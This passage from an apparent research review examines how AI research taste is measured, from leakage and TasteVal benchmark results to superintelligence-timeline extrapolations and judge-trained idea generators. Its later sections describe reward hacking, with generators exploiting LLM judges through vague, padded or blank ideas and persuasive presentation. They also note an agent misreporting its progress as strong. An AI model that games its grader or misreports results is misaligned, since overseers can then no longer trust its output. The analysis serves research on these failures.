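Jiang's test is exposed to leakage. It treats papers from June 2023 onwards as future work, but Llama 3.3 has training data up to December 2023. Jiang describes those six months as a safety margin, but a safety margin would have to come after the training data ends. The model could have read papers from the first fifth of the 30-month window. One idea that counts as a success, an adapter for steering image generation, matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so the model may have known it. Leakage probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the two groups of ideas, since both came from the same model, but it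 may have inflated both match rates. Counting only papers from 2024 onwards would fix this.

A model that judges papers by their likely citations can remember that a paper became famous. Tong and colleagues check for this well by testing a model on papers published after its release. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came out at the end of July 2025, so it cannot have seen papers from September to December. On 194 pairs of papers from those months, training raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. The untrained model scored almost the same on older papers, so there is no sign that memory helped it. GPT-5.4 was tested only on older papers, so memory may have contributed to its 81.6%.

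Four of the six models in IdeaTaste came out in 2026 and might have seen some of the reference papers in training. They matched fewer human ideas than the two older models (14% of the human level compared with 26%), whereas leakage would produce the opposite. Since the models differ in many other ways, Zhong and colleagues also split the reference papers at March 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data ends. Relative to the human level, the model did better on the papers it might have seen in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. This is good evidence that leakage did not matter much for that model.

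The safest test is to collect proposals now and compare them with the papers that communities publish next. Zhong and colleagues plan to do this with a public leaderboard. However, researchers already write some of their papers with AI help, and if they also take ideas from the same models, the proposals will match the later papers because the models influenced those papers. A laboratory that wants to know whether its system can anticipate a field should keep the system's proposals private until the papers are out, though it can't stop other researchers from getting similar ideas from similar models.

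## What do tests with fast experimental feedback show about AI research taste?

An experiment's result, unlike a citation count, does not depend on what other researchers chose to pursue, and in some parts of AI research experiments take only hours. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests AI systems on problems of this kind. The best system now does better on average than the best human attempts, but this result covers only improving a score on problems that somebody else chose.

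### Separating the ideas from the code

In each TasteVal run, a Researcher model decides what to try and describes the experiment in words. A Coder model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results without interpreting them. Human participants direct the same Coder, so neither people nor models gain much from being good programmers. A monitoring model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

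The eight tasks are secret, to keep solutions out of future training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one that they had left out of the benchmark. Participants get about 5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages. They must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model to predict good-quality text in each language. All nine languages count equally, although there are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, which means repeating the Zulu pages four or five times. Later experiments might remove spam or reduce the repetition, and participants can compare the results with the first to see whether either change helps.

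A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, and time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40. The Researcher sees a validation score for each submission, but the final result comes from separate test data that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. They recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas and paid them to read the literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, so the test compares a model's average run with the best attempt from about three people.

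### Measuring taste in GPU hours

A participant with good taste should need fewer experiments to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure taste by computing time:

*compute multiplier* = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passed after 20, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model instead finished its 40 hours with a score that the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25x.

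This comparison works only when the model and the expert are fairly close in ability. A model that never matches the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier however bad it is, and a model that passes the expert's best score gets no credit for any further improvement. The oldest models are therefore compared with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5, and the results are converted into expert units. The figure for Opus 5.5 depends partly on that conversion.

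The table also gives each model's final score, with 95% intervals in brackets, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Participant | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
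| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose entire interval is above the experts' level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which each refused one), and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, so a laboratory could buy about 32 Opus 5.5 runs for the price of one expert run.

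### Why one measure accelerates and the other does not

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method in many ways, including comparing every model directly with the experts, and the recent doubling time stayed between about 2.5 and 3 months. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace over the whole period.

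Both trends can be true because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert's score is 0.7 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.8 has a compute multiplier of 0.25x, a model that finishes at 0.9 has 0.5x, and a model that finishes at 1.0 has 1x. Each extra tenth of a point doubles the multiplier. If final scores grow by a steady percentage each year, they gain more tenths each year than the year before, so the compute multiplier grows by a larger percentage each year.

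This probably explains some of the acceleration, though real runs are less regular than the example. The compute multiplier is the right measure for a lab that is short of GPUs and wants to know how much it can get out of them. The final scores are the right measure of how much better the results are, and Opus 5.5's are about 14% above the best expert's.

### Old ingredients, single runs and missing scores

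To see whether the models had original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an LLM with web search classify 540 of their final submissions. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, and "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one component. To count as "invented", a submission needed a component that did not exist in the literature. The LLM classified none of the 540 as invented, nor any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Failing to find an idea's source would make the LLM overcount inventions, so the absence of any is fairly convincing.

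But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining known methods may be the best way to use 40 GPU hours on a problem with a clear score. The result shows that a system can beat experts on TasteVal without inventing anything, but not whether it could invent something if a problem required it.

The models also did too little to account for noise. Unlike the best experts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed to see how much the score varied. If a researcher tries 20 equally good variations of a method, the highest score will typically be nearly two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Mistaking that luck for an improvement does limited damage on TasteVal, because the next few experiments give more chances to notice the error. In a field where each experiment takes a year,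 a researcher could spend several years building on an improvement that wasn't real.

Fable 5.1 also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, and it rarely stopped one early unless the code was faulty. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. The best of them proposed about 49 experiments per run, twice as many as Opus 5.5.

More thinking seems to encourage better habits. In one variant, Opus 5 had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It commonly wrote down numerical predictions before running experiments, and the conditions under which it would abandon them. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

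Most research problems don't come with a scoring program. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring rule, the validation data and the scores. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.06x. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that matched its guess at the hidden test data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. No expert attempted these versions, so it's unclear whether hiding this information would have hurt people's results as much.

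### Predicting a result before running the experiment

Someone who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 TasteVal experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the validation scores. They divided each error by the typical change between one score and the next in that run. For example, if a run's scores typically changed by 0.04 and the prediction was off by 0.02, the error was 0.5.

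Predicting that a run's score will stay at its last value gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and at the current pace they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier. This suggests that the recent gains in taste come largely from something other than better prediction, though the two scales are hard to compare.

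In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a simpler question: which of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, will do better on most of the standard tests? They took both methods in each pair from the same conference paper to make the comparison fair. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it summaries of related earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 52% before training.

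Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing can score well below 50%. The untrained models may therefore have done better than random guessing, although the paper describes them as no better. Some of the gain from training may come from more consistent answers, as with the citation judge of Tong and colleagues.

Researchers mostly publish new methods that beat old ones, so a judge could score well by always choosing the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. They also tested 289 other features suggested by an LLM, such as how specialised an idea is. Accuracy averaged 81% when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 69% when it was not, so the system seems to rely partly on such features.

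The system's lead over human researchers could be due to luck. Groups of five NLP researchers judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. The difference is seven pairs, or about 1.5 standard errors if the system's mistakes and the researchers' are unrelated.

The experts also agreed with each other less than the published figure suggests. Each expert's answer matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between conference reviewers. But that vote included the expert's own answer, and five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The experts therefore had little shared judgement on this question for a model to beat.

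The most relevant test used 33 pairs, each matching a new idea with an existing method, from projects that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out. None of the projects was public, and about half of the ideas came from an AI. The system had to predict whether each new idea would beat the existing method, and it was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the existing method might also score well, since many of the new ideas were disappointing, so the 63.6% means little without knowing how often the existing methods won.

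Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not improve its accuracy, which was about 48%. The successful version gives only an answer, which could help a laboratory decide what to run first but wouldn't show how to improve an idea. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later trained much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of question, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Leaderboards provide many results, but when two methods come from different papers, a difference in setup can determine which one scores better.

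### When the project takes longer

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents less help than TasteVal, which gives the Researcher a dependable Coder and a new score every few hours. It used the code from five 2025 papers that leading conferences had singled out, removing each paper's new method but leaving the data, the tests and the older methods. An agent running on GPT-5 had to invent its own method and do all the programming, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

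The agent beat the older methods in one of 15 attempts. On average, it completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks that made up each project. It succeeded in explaining a model's predictions from data recorded over time, where it also beat the human authors' overall result. In that attempt, the agent did 31% better than the older method on one of two measures and 8% worse on the other.

Results usually stopped improving after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 didn't help. To test whether the ideas were the problem, Garikaparthi and colleagues told some agents the main idea of the missing method. Those agents mostly still failed to match the older methods. One wrote a plan that followed the hint faithfully, but its program never produced any of the data the method needed. Poor execution was therefore a large part of the problem, and TasteVal's design removes most of it.

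The agents also showed poor judgement. One project was about teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, the agents combined the same two techniques every time and gave the results different names. They tended to settle early on an approach close to the code they had been given, although their instructions encouraged them to search the literature. In another project, an agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the older method's was 3,395. Another agent, running on Opus 4.5, noticed that its log file had stopped changing. The training had crashed, but the agent assumed the file was slow to update and waited for hours.

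These agents used models from 2025. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both have a compute multiplier of 0.12x on TasteVal, so their failures are a poor guide to what Opus 5.5 would do. Runs by newer models keep improving for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

The two projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran with Opus 4.8 are more informative, because that model is close to the best experts on TasteVal, at 0.84x. Its agents still gave up their boldest hypotheses too soon. The agents also had to write their own code and papers, so the projects tested more than their choice of experiments. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a model with expert-level results on TasteVal will make good decisions over a longer project.

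### Research taste in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters care about research taste because AI laboratories have limited compute for experiments. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier", because a model that picks the right experiments gets more information from the same hardware. Models with better taste could then help build models with even better taste.

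*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online post, describes how AI systems might improve their own research taste at a runaway pace. Suppose that AI researchers as good as the top human experts work on doubling their own taste, and that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit into five years, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. In reality, the pattern would break before then. If each doubling takes longer than the last because the remaining problems are harder, there is no runaway improvement.

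The AI Futures Model, a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes this possibility. One of its inputs is how quickly taste improves as AI systems' general capabilities improve. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that input with their own measurement. They found that the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, the doubling took about 8 points in the original model.

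| Result of the simulation | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that improvements in taste alone cause a runaway | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues, that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast, and that a trend found on one GPU holds for laboratories that run many large experiments at once. Progress so far has come from tuning and combining known methods, and it may slow if further gains require new ideas. The extrapolations could also underestimate progress, since the tests made little effort to get the best out of each model and AI laboratories may not yet train directly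 for this skill.

Even without these doubts, the measurement is too uncertain to replace the old assumption, because its 95% interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, includes the original value of about 8. The table shows how sensitive the forecast is to this one number. It does not show that superintelligence will arrive 19 months sooner.

A second calculation in the same paper adds the TasteVal trend to an economic model of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress. The result depends heavily on full automation. Progress sustains itself under most of the model's estimates if AI directs every experiment and laboratories spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more optimistic estimates, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.

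### Does the skill carry over to choosing problems?

These tests leave out the choice of problem. *TastyBench* separates this from "tactical" taste, which covers designing experiments and interpreting their results. Plans to have AI systems automate alignment research depend on both, but TasteVal tests only tactical taste.

There are reasons to expect some of the skill learned from fast experiments to carry over to choosing research problems. Choosing a problem involves judging whether a method is likely to work and whether a result could be noise, and fast experiments give practice at both. A person sees only a few research directions succeed or fail each year, whereas a model could learn from thousands of short experiments. Researchers also often run a small pilot study before committing to a direction, so part of that slow decision gets fast feedback.

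The TasteVal results offer some support. The compute multiplier has risen closely in step with general capability, and if general ability caused the gains, it may improve the choice of problems too. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off after 5 hours, the models ranked almost the same as after 40 (a correlation of 0.94). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rankings came from the same runs on the same tasks. When scores were hidden and the models had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, they lost about half of their multiplier, which could be taken as evidence for or against.

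One argument against tests with fast feedback is that they favor quick gains over larger, slower ones. Suppose one research direction improves a score by 1 point within a day and then stops, while another shows nothing for three weeks and then adds 10 points. A participant with 40 GPU hours should choose the first, and a system that learns from many such runs will learn to prefer similar directions. Neural networks took decades to overtake their rivals, so a funder with this preference would have rejected them.

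The value of a research problem also depends on things that quick experiments don't measure, such as whether other people can use the answer. People learn to judge this by seeing what happened to earlier research in a particular field, and practice at raising test scores doesn't teach it. Opus 5's results may reflect this difference. It scored slightly above the experts on TasteVal but did about as well as guessing on TASTE, which Baig and colleagues score against experts' preferences. TASTE is too small, and its labels depend too much on individual experts' preferences, for this to be strong evidence.

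Practice with fast feedback probably helps with the parts of problem choice that amount to predicting results, and much less with judging what is worth knowing. Nobody has tested this directly. One could ask the 20 TasteVal models and a group of experienced researchers to choose from the same list of open problems, then have teams work on a random sample of the choices for several months without knowing who had picked them. If models with higher compute multipliers also picked better problems, the skill would appear to transfer to problem choice. A simpler first step would be to give TasteVal participants a single budget and several problems, only some with much room for improvement, and see who notices which ones those are.

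## What happens when ideas are selected or trained to please a judge?

A laboratory can generate many ideas and keep the one a judge scores highest, or it can train the generator until most of its ideas score highly. Either way, the judge's errors matter more than when it scores a single idea, because the high-scoring ideas tend to be ones it overrates.

### Choosing the best of many ideas

Suppose that the true worth of ideas and the judge's scores both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is *r*. An idea with a score of *s* then has an expected worth of *r* × *s*. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of *N* ideas,

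*expected worth of the chosen idea* = *r* × *m*(*N*)

Here *m*(*N*) is the average value of the highest of *N* random draws from the bell curve. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000, so increasing the number of ideas tenfold raises it by less than a third.

When a judge with *r* = 0.2 scores 100 ideas, the top-scored idea has an expected worth of about 0.50, which is better than 69% of ideas. Choosing from 1,000 ideas raises this to 0.65. A judge with *r* = 0.4 reaches 1.00 with 100 ideas, while the weaker judge would need about two million. The weaker judge's top-scored idea out of 100 still has about a 30% chance of being worse than the average idea.

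A correlation of 0.2 means the judge picks the better of two ideas about 56% of the time. The true figure may be lower, since Si and colleagues found no clear relation between how ideas were rated before and after researchers carried them out.

Chatbot answers seem to follow a similar pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much one can gain by optimising answers against a reward model that has learned from *M* comparisons. Their theory puts the gain roughly in proportion to

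√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *K* measures how far the optimisation moves the answers away from what the original model would write. When a judge picks the best of *N* answers, *K* is about log *N* − 1. Choosing from more answers therefore stops helping at some point unless the judge also learns from more comparisons.

In a test of the theory, a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences, and small models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons it had judged. Each small model then picked the answer it rated best from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The best true reward each small model achieved closely followed the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, although log *M* itself fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. None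 of the prompts tested research ideas as such, but the result supports treating optimisation as a choice among random draws.

### Scores that reward presentation

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are random. Suppose instead that the judge is partly responding to persuasive presentation:

*score* = 0.2 × *worth* + 0.6 × *presentation* + 0.77 × *noise*

If all three are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the score's correlation with worth is still 0.2. The best-scored of 100 ideas again has an expected worth of 0.50, but its expected presentation is 1.50, so the judge has mostly selected for good writing.

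Now suppose the generator varies its style more, so that the standard deviation of presentation doubles to 2. The correlation between score and worth falls to 0.14, and the winner's expected worth falls from 0.50 to 0.35. But the winning score rises from about 2.5 to 3.6, so someone who looked only at the scores would think the ideas had improved.

Training can make the presentation of every idea more persuasive. If presentation improves by 2 points for each idea, the average score rises by 1.2 while the average worth stays the same. Worth falls if the persuasive writing also displaces useful content, such as part of the experimental plan. Suppose each added point of presentation lowers worth by 0.3 points. The average worth then drops by 0.6, but the average score still rises by about 1.1.

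When ideas are selected or trained to please a judge, the judge's score can keep rising after their true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for chatbot answers, using a large reward model instead of people to measure true quality. As optimisation went further, true quality first rose and then declined.

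### What a pilot experiment adds

A pilot experiment gives the laboratory a second measure of an idea's worth, one that doesn't depend on how well the proposal is written. Suppose a pilot's result has a correlation of 0.5 with an idea's true worth and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. The judge could then shortlist ten of the 100 ideas, and the laboratory could pilot all ten and choose the one with the best result.

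| How the laboratory chooses | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| Judge with *r* = 0.2 picks from 100 ideas | 0.50 |
| Same judge picks from 1,000 ideas | 0.65 |
| Pilots of ten ideas drawn at random | 0.77 |
| Judge with *r* = 0.4 picks from 100 ideas | 1.00 |
| Judge with *r* = 0.2 shortlists ten of 100, then pilots | 1.09 |
| Pilots of all 100 ideas, without a judge | 1.25 |

Running ten pilots more than doubles the expected value of the chosen idea, and running the other 90 would add little. With the 45-minute limit used in Kanke's study, ten pilots would take at most seven and a half hours on one machine. The weak judge is still useful because shortlisting with it raises the result from 0.77 to 1.09.

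Pilots also protect against persuasive writing. In the example where presentation varied twice as much, the judge's favourite idea had an expected worth of 0.35. If the same judge only draws up the shortlist and the final choice depends on pilot results, the chosen idea's expected worth is about 1.00.

The benefit depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.5. If a pilot is only as informative as the judge, with a correlation of 0.2, the shortlist and ten pilots give 0.64, about the same as having the judge pick from 1,000 ideas. A pilot would be that weak if effects at small scale often disappeared at large scale, or if an AI agent ran it as carelessly as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. It would also be biased if it favoured ideas that work quickly. A laboratory could estimate the correlation by also running full tests on some ideas with poor pilot results.

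### Training a generator to win comparisons

Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and proposes a follow-up idea, also as a title and abstract. It writes a group of *G* ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair in the group. An idea's reward is its win rate:

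*reward* = *number of ideas it beats* / (*G* − 1)

In a group of eight ideas, for example, the judge makes 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. Reinforcement learning, the general method also used to train the judge, then favours the ideas with above-average rewards.

Win rates avoid having to put a number on a single idea, but they only measure how ideas compare with each other. The best of eight bad ideas gets the same reward as the best of eight good ones. If every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always 0.5, so you can't tell from it whether the generator is improving.

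Tong and colleagues therefore compared the trained generators with the same models before training, using 200 held-out papers. Three LLMs (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided by majority vote which idea had more potential impact. The larger generator, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of its comparisons, and the smaller one won 76.5%. The results were similar on 200 papers from later in the year.

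The larger generator's average win rate against ideas from the three LLMs rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% afterwards. The trained generator won most of its comparisons with GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but only 43.0% of those with Gemini 3 Pro. The three LLMs were also the judges here, so each voted on its own ideas, which may have lowered the generator's win rate.

Much of the improvement did not require learning from citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on citations, the larger generator still won 73.0% of comparisons with its original version. Using the citation-trained judge raised the win rate by 8.5 points, or 12.5 on the later papers. The gain on the later papers is unlikely to be luck, so learning from citations probably did help. But the untrained judge was much worse at predicting citations, and three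 other LLMs still preferred the ideas from the generator trained with it. One explanation is that the ideas are better, and another is that LLMs share preferences about how an idea should sound.

Nobody carried out the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and no person judged them in these comparisons. The win rates show that a generator can learn to satisfy LLM judges it did not train on. This is harder than satisfying the judge it trained on, but it isn't evidence of future impact.

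### Learning one researcher's preferences

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modeled one person's taste instead of a whole community's. They collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five LLMs each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers and three LLMs each rated all 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores.

They then tested every reward model on requests it had not trained on. The table shows how often the models predicted which of two ideas a PhD researcher preferred.

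| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| One of the three LLMs | 54% to 67% | 46% to 62% |

Each researcher's own model did best, but the other PhD researcher's model was nearly as good. This suggests that the two researchers' tastes largely overlapped, and that using human ratings mattered more than whose ratings they were. The comparison with models that learned from LLM ratings is harder to interpret, because those models were also given a literature review that the other two were not.

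Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small idea generator with 8 billion parameters. They expected the generator to learn shortcuts, such as polished descriptions or claims about experiments that nobody had run, so they added three safeguards. A second model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it. A third model marks the idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each missing mark subtracts a quarter of a point. Long or badly formatted answers also lose points. For example, an idea with a taste score of 4.5, marks of 3 on all five qualities and a length halfway between the target and the length that draws the maximum penalty would score 4.5 − 1.25 − 1 = 2.25.

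The two PhD researchers each compared ideas from a generator tailored to them with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much larger but older model. One preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, for a total of 36 of 60. Random choices would produce a total at least that high about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that tailoring works for people. The three LLM raters preferred ideas from their own generators in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs.

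The generator depends on its safeguards, mainly the penalties for poor quality. Gu and colleagues trained a version without these penalties for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the LLM raters. Terra preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 pairs, even though both versions had trained on a model of Terra's taste. Without the penalties, the generator may have found ideas that the reward model overrated, but confirming this would require comparing the two versions' taste scores. Removing the neutral rewriting mattered less. The full version won 45 of 76 pairs, which could be luck.

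In another of their tests, selection did not help. An untrained generator wrote eight ideas for each request, and the reward model picked the one it predicted Terra would like best. Against the fully trained generator, the picked ideas won 16 of 76 comparisons, the same as when the untrained generator wrote only one idea per request. The reward model could predict Terra's preferences fairly well, so the eight ideas may have been too similar for selection to make a difference. The selection formula measures worth in standard deviations of the pool, and a standard deviation is very small when the ideas are nearly the same.

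As with Scientific Thinker, nobody carried out the ideas. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas close to their own, so a tailored generator that learns this preference may, even when it works perfectly, show researchers fewer ideas they would not have thought of themselves.

### When a generator exploits its judge

Two teams have seen idea generators exploit a judge during training. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) gave a generator the question behind a published paper and rewarded it when an LLM judge decided that its idea matched the paper's method. The generator learned to write ideas that were very long, vague or full of irrelevant detail. In one case, it left a gap where the idea should have been. The judge had access to the published paper, so it filled the gap itself, compared its own answer with the paper and approved the match.

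Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge and tested versions of it on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. When a single model judged each idea, 15% of its approvals were wrong. Their final design, in which two models debate the idea before a third decides, made no wrong approvals on these examples, but it also rejected about 70% of the ideas that really matched. The team had used the same examples to choose the design, so it would probably make some wrong approvals on new ones.

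Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model scored higher than the original model on novelty (3.43 vs. 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 vs. 2.93) but slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 vs. 3.29). The trained model picked the best of its own ten attempts at each question, while the original model made only one, so selection may explain part of the improvement.

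In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of over-optimisation in research planning. They had an LLM go through thousands of papers and extract from each a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan. A generator wrote plans for these goals, and a fixed copy of the original model graded them against the requirements, which the generator could not see. The reward was the share of requirements a plan satisfied. Early plans kept getting longer because a longer plan is likely to cover more requirements, so the team limited plans to 750 words.

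A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, also graded the plans, but its scores weren't used in training. At first both graders' scores rose. After about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Sonnet's began to diverge from them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have misled the weaker grader. The training grader's scores for efficient use of money and effort also rose, while Sonnet's fell.

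Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the original model's plans with those of the trained model at step 100, before the scores diverged. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans overall 70% of the time and expected them to lead to better results 73% of the time. But they rated those plans more feasible only 36% of the time and clearer to carry out only 44% of the time.

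*DeepInnovator* (2026) takes a similar precaution during training by separating the model's score for an idea from its suggestions for improving it, so that the generator cannot use the suggestions to work out what earns a high score. Goel and colleagues used a simpler method, stopping when an independent grader's scores levelled off, but this requires a second grader with different weaknesses, and developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use. Even without training, when a model keeps revising its work in response to an evaluator, the evaluator's scores can go on rising while the quality falls, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

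### Rewards from experimental results

If judges are easy to exploit, a developer could instead reward ideas for how they perform when tested. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code, runs hundreds of experiments in parallel and returns the results. They applied it to two problems. The first was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, starting from an accuracy of 48.0%. The second was to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a fixed standard, starting from 35.9 minutes.

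They first used the results to guide a search, without retraining the idea generator. In each of ten rounds, they gave the generator earlier ideas and their scores. It then wrote variations on the ideas that had beaten the starting method, along with entirely new ideas, and the share of variations grew over time. The search raised accuracy in mathematics to 69.4% and cut the training time to 19.7 minutes. In an early comparison, it clearly beat picking the best of the same number of ideas written without feedback.

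For mathematics, the best result, 69.4%, was about the same as the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The 69.4% is the highest of about 500 scores on one set of problems, so luck probably inflates it a little but can't explain a gain of 21 points. On training speed, human experts were far ahead, with a record of 2.1 minutes.

The team then used the same results as rewards to train an idea generator. The average accuracy of its ideas in mathematics rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. A failed program counted as zero, so the generator could raise its average just by proposing ideas that were easier to code. For example, if every working idea scored 45%, an increase in working programs from 56% to 76% would explain the whole gain.

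The generator did learn to favour safe ideas. On the training-speed problem, 51 of its first 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: swapping a standard component of the network for a similar one, and averaging saved copies of the model. By the end of training, 119 of 128 were. The generator also reasoned for less time before answering, probably because longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas that failed to run. Si and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer ones, but neither helped much in early tests.

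A loss of variety matters because a laboratory usually wants one excellent idea, not many acceptable ones. Suppose that training raises the average quality of ideas by half a standard deviation but halves their spread. Even with a perfect judge, the best of 100 ideas would fall from 2.51 standard deviations above the original average to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.51, or 1.75. This may be why the search did better than the training, since the search kept generating new ideas and only had to find one good result.

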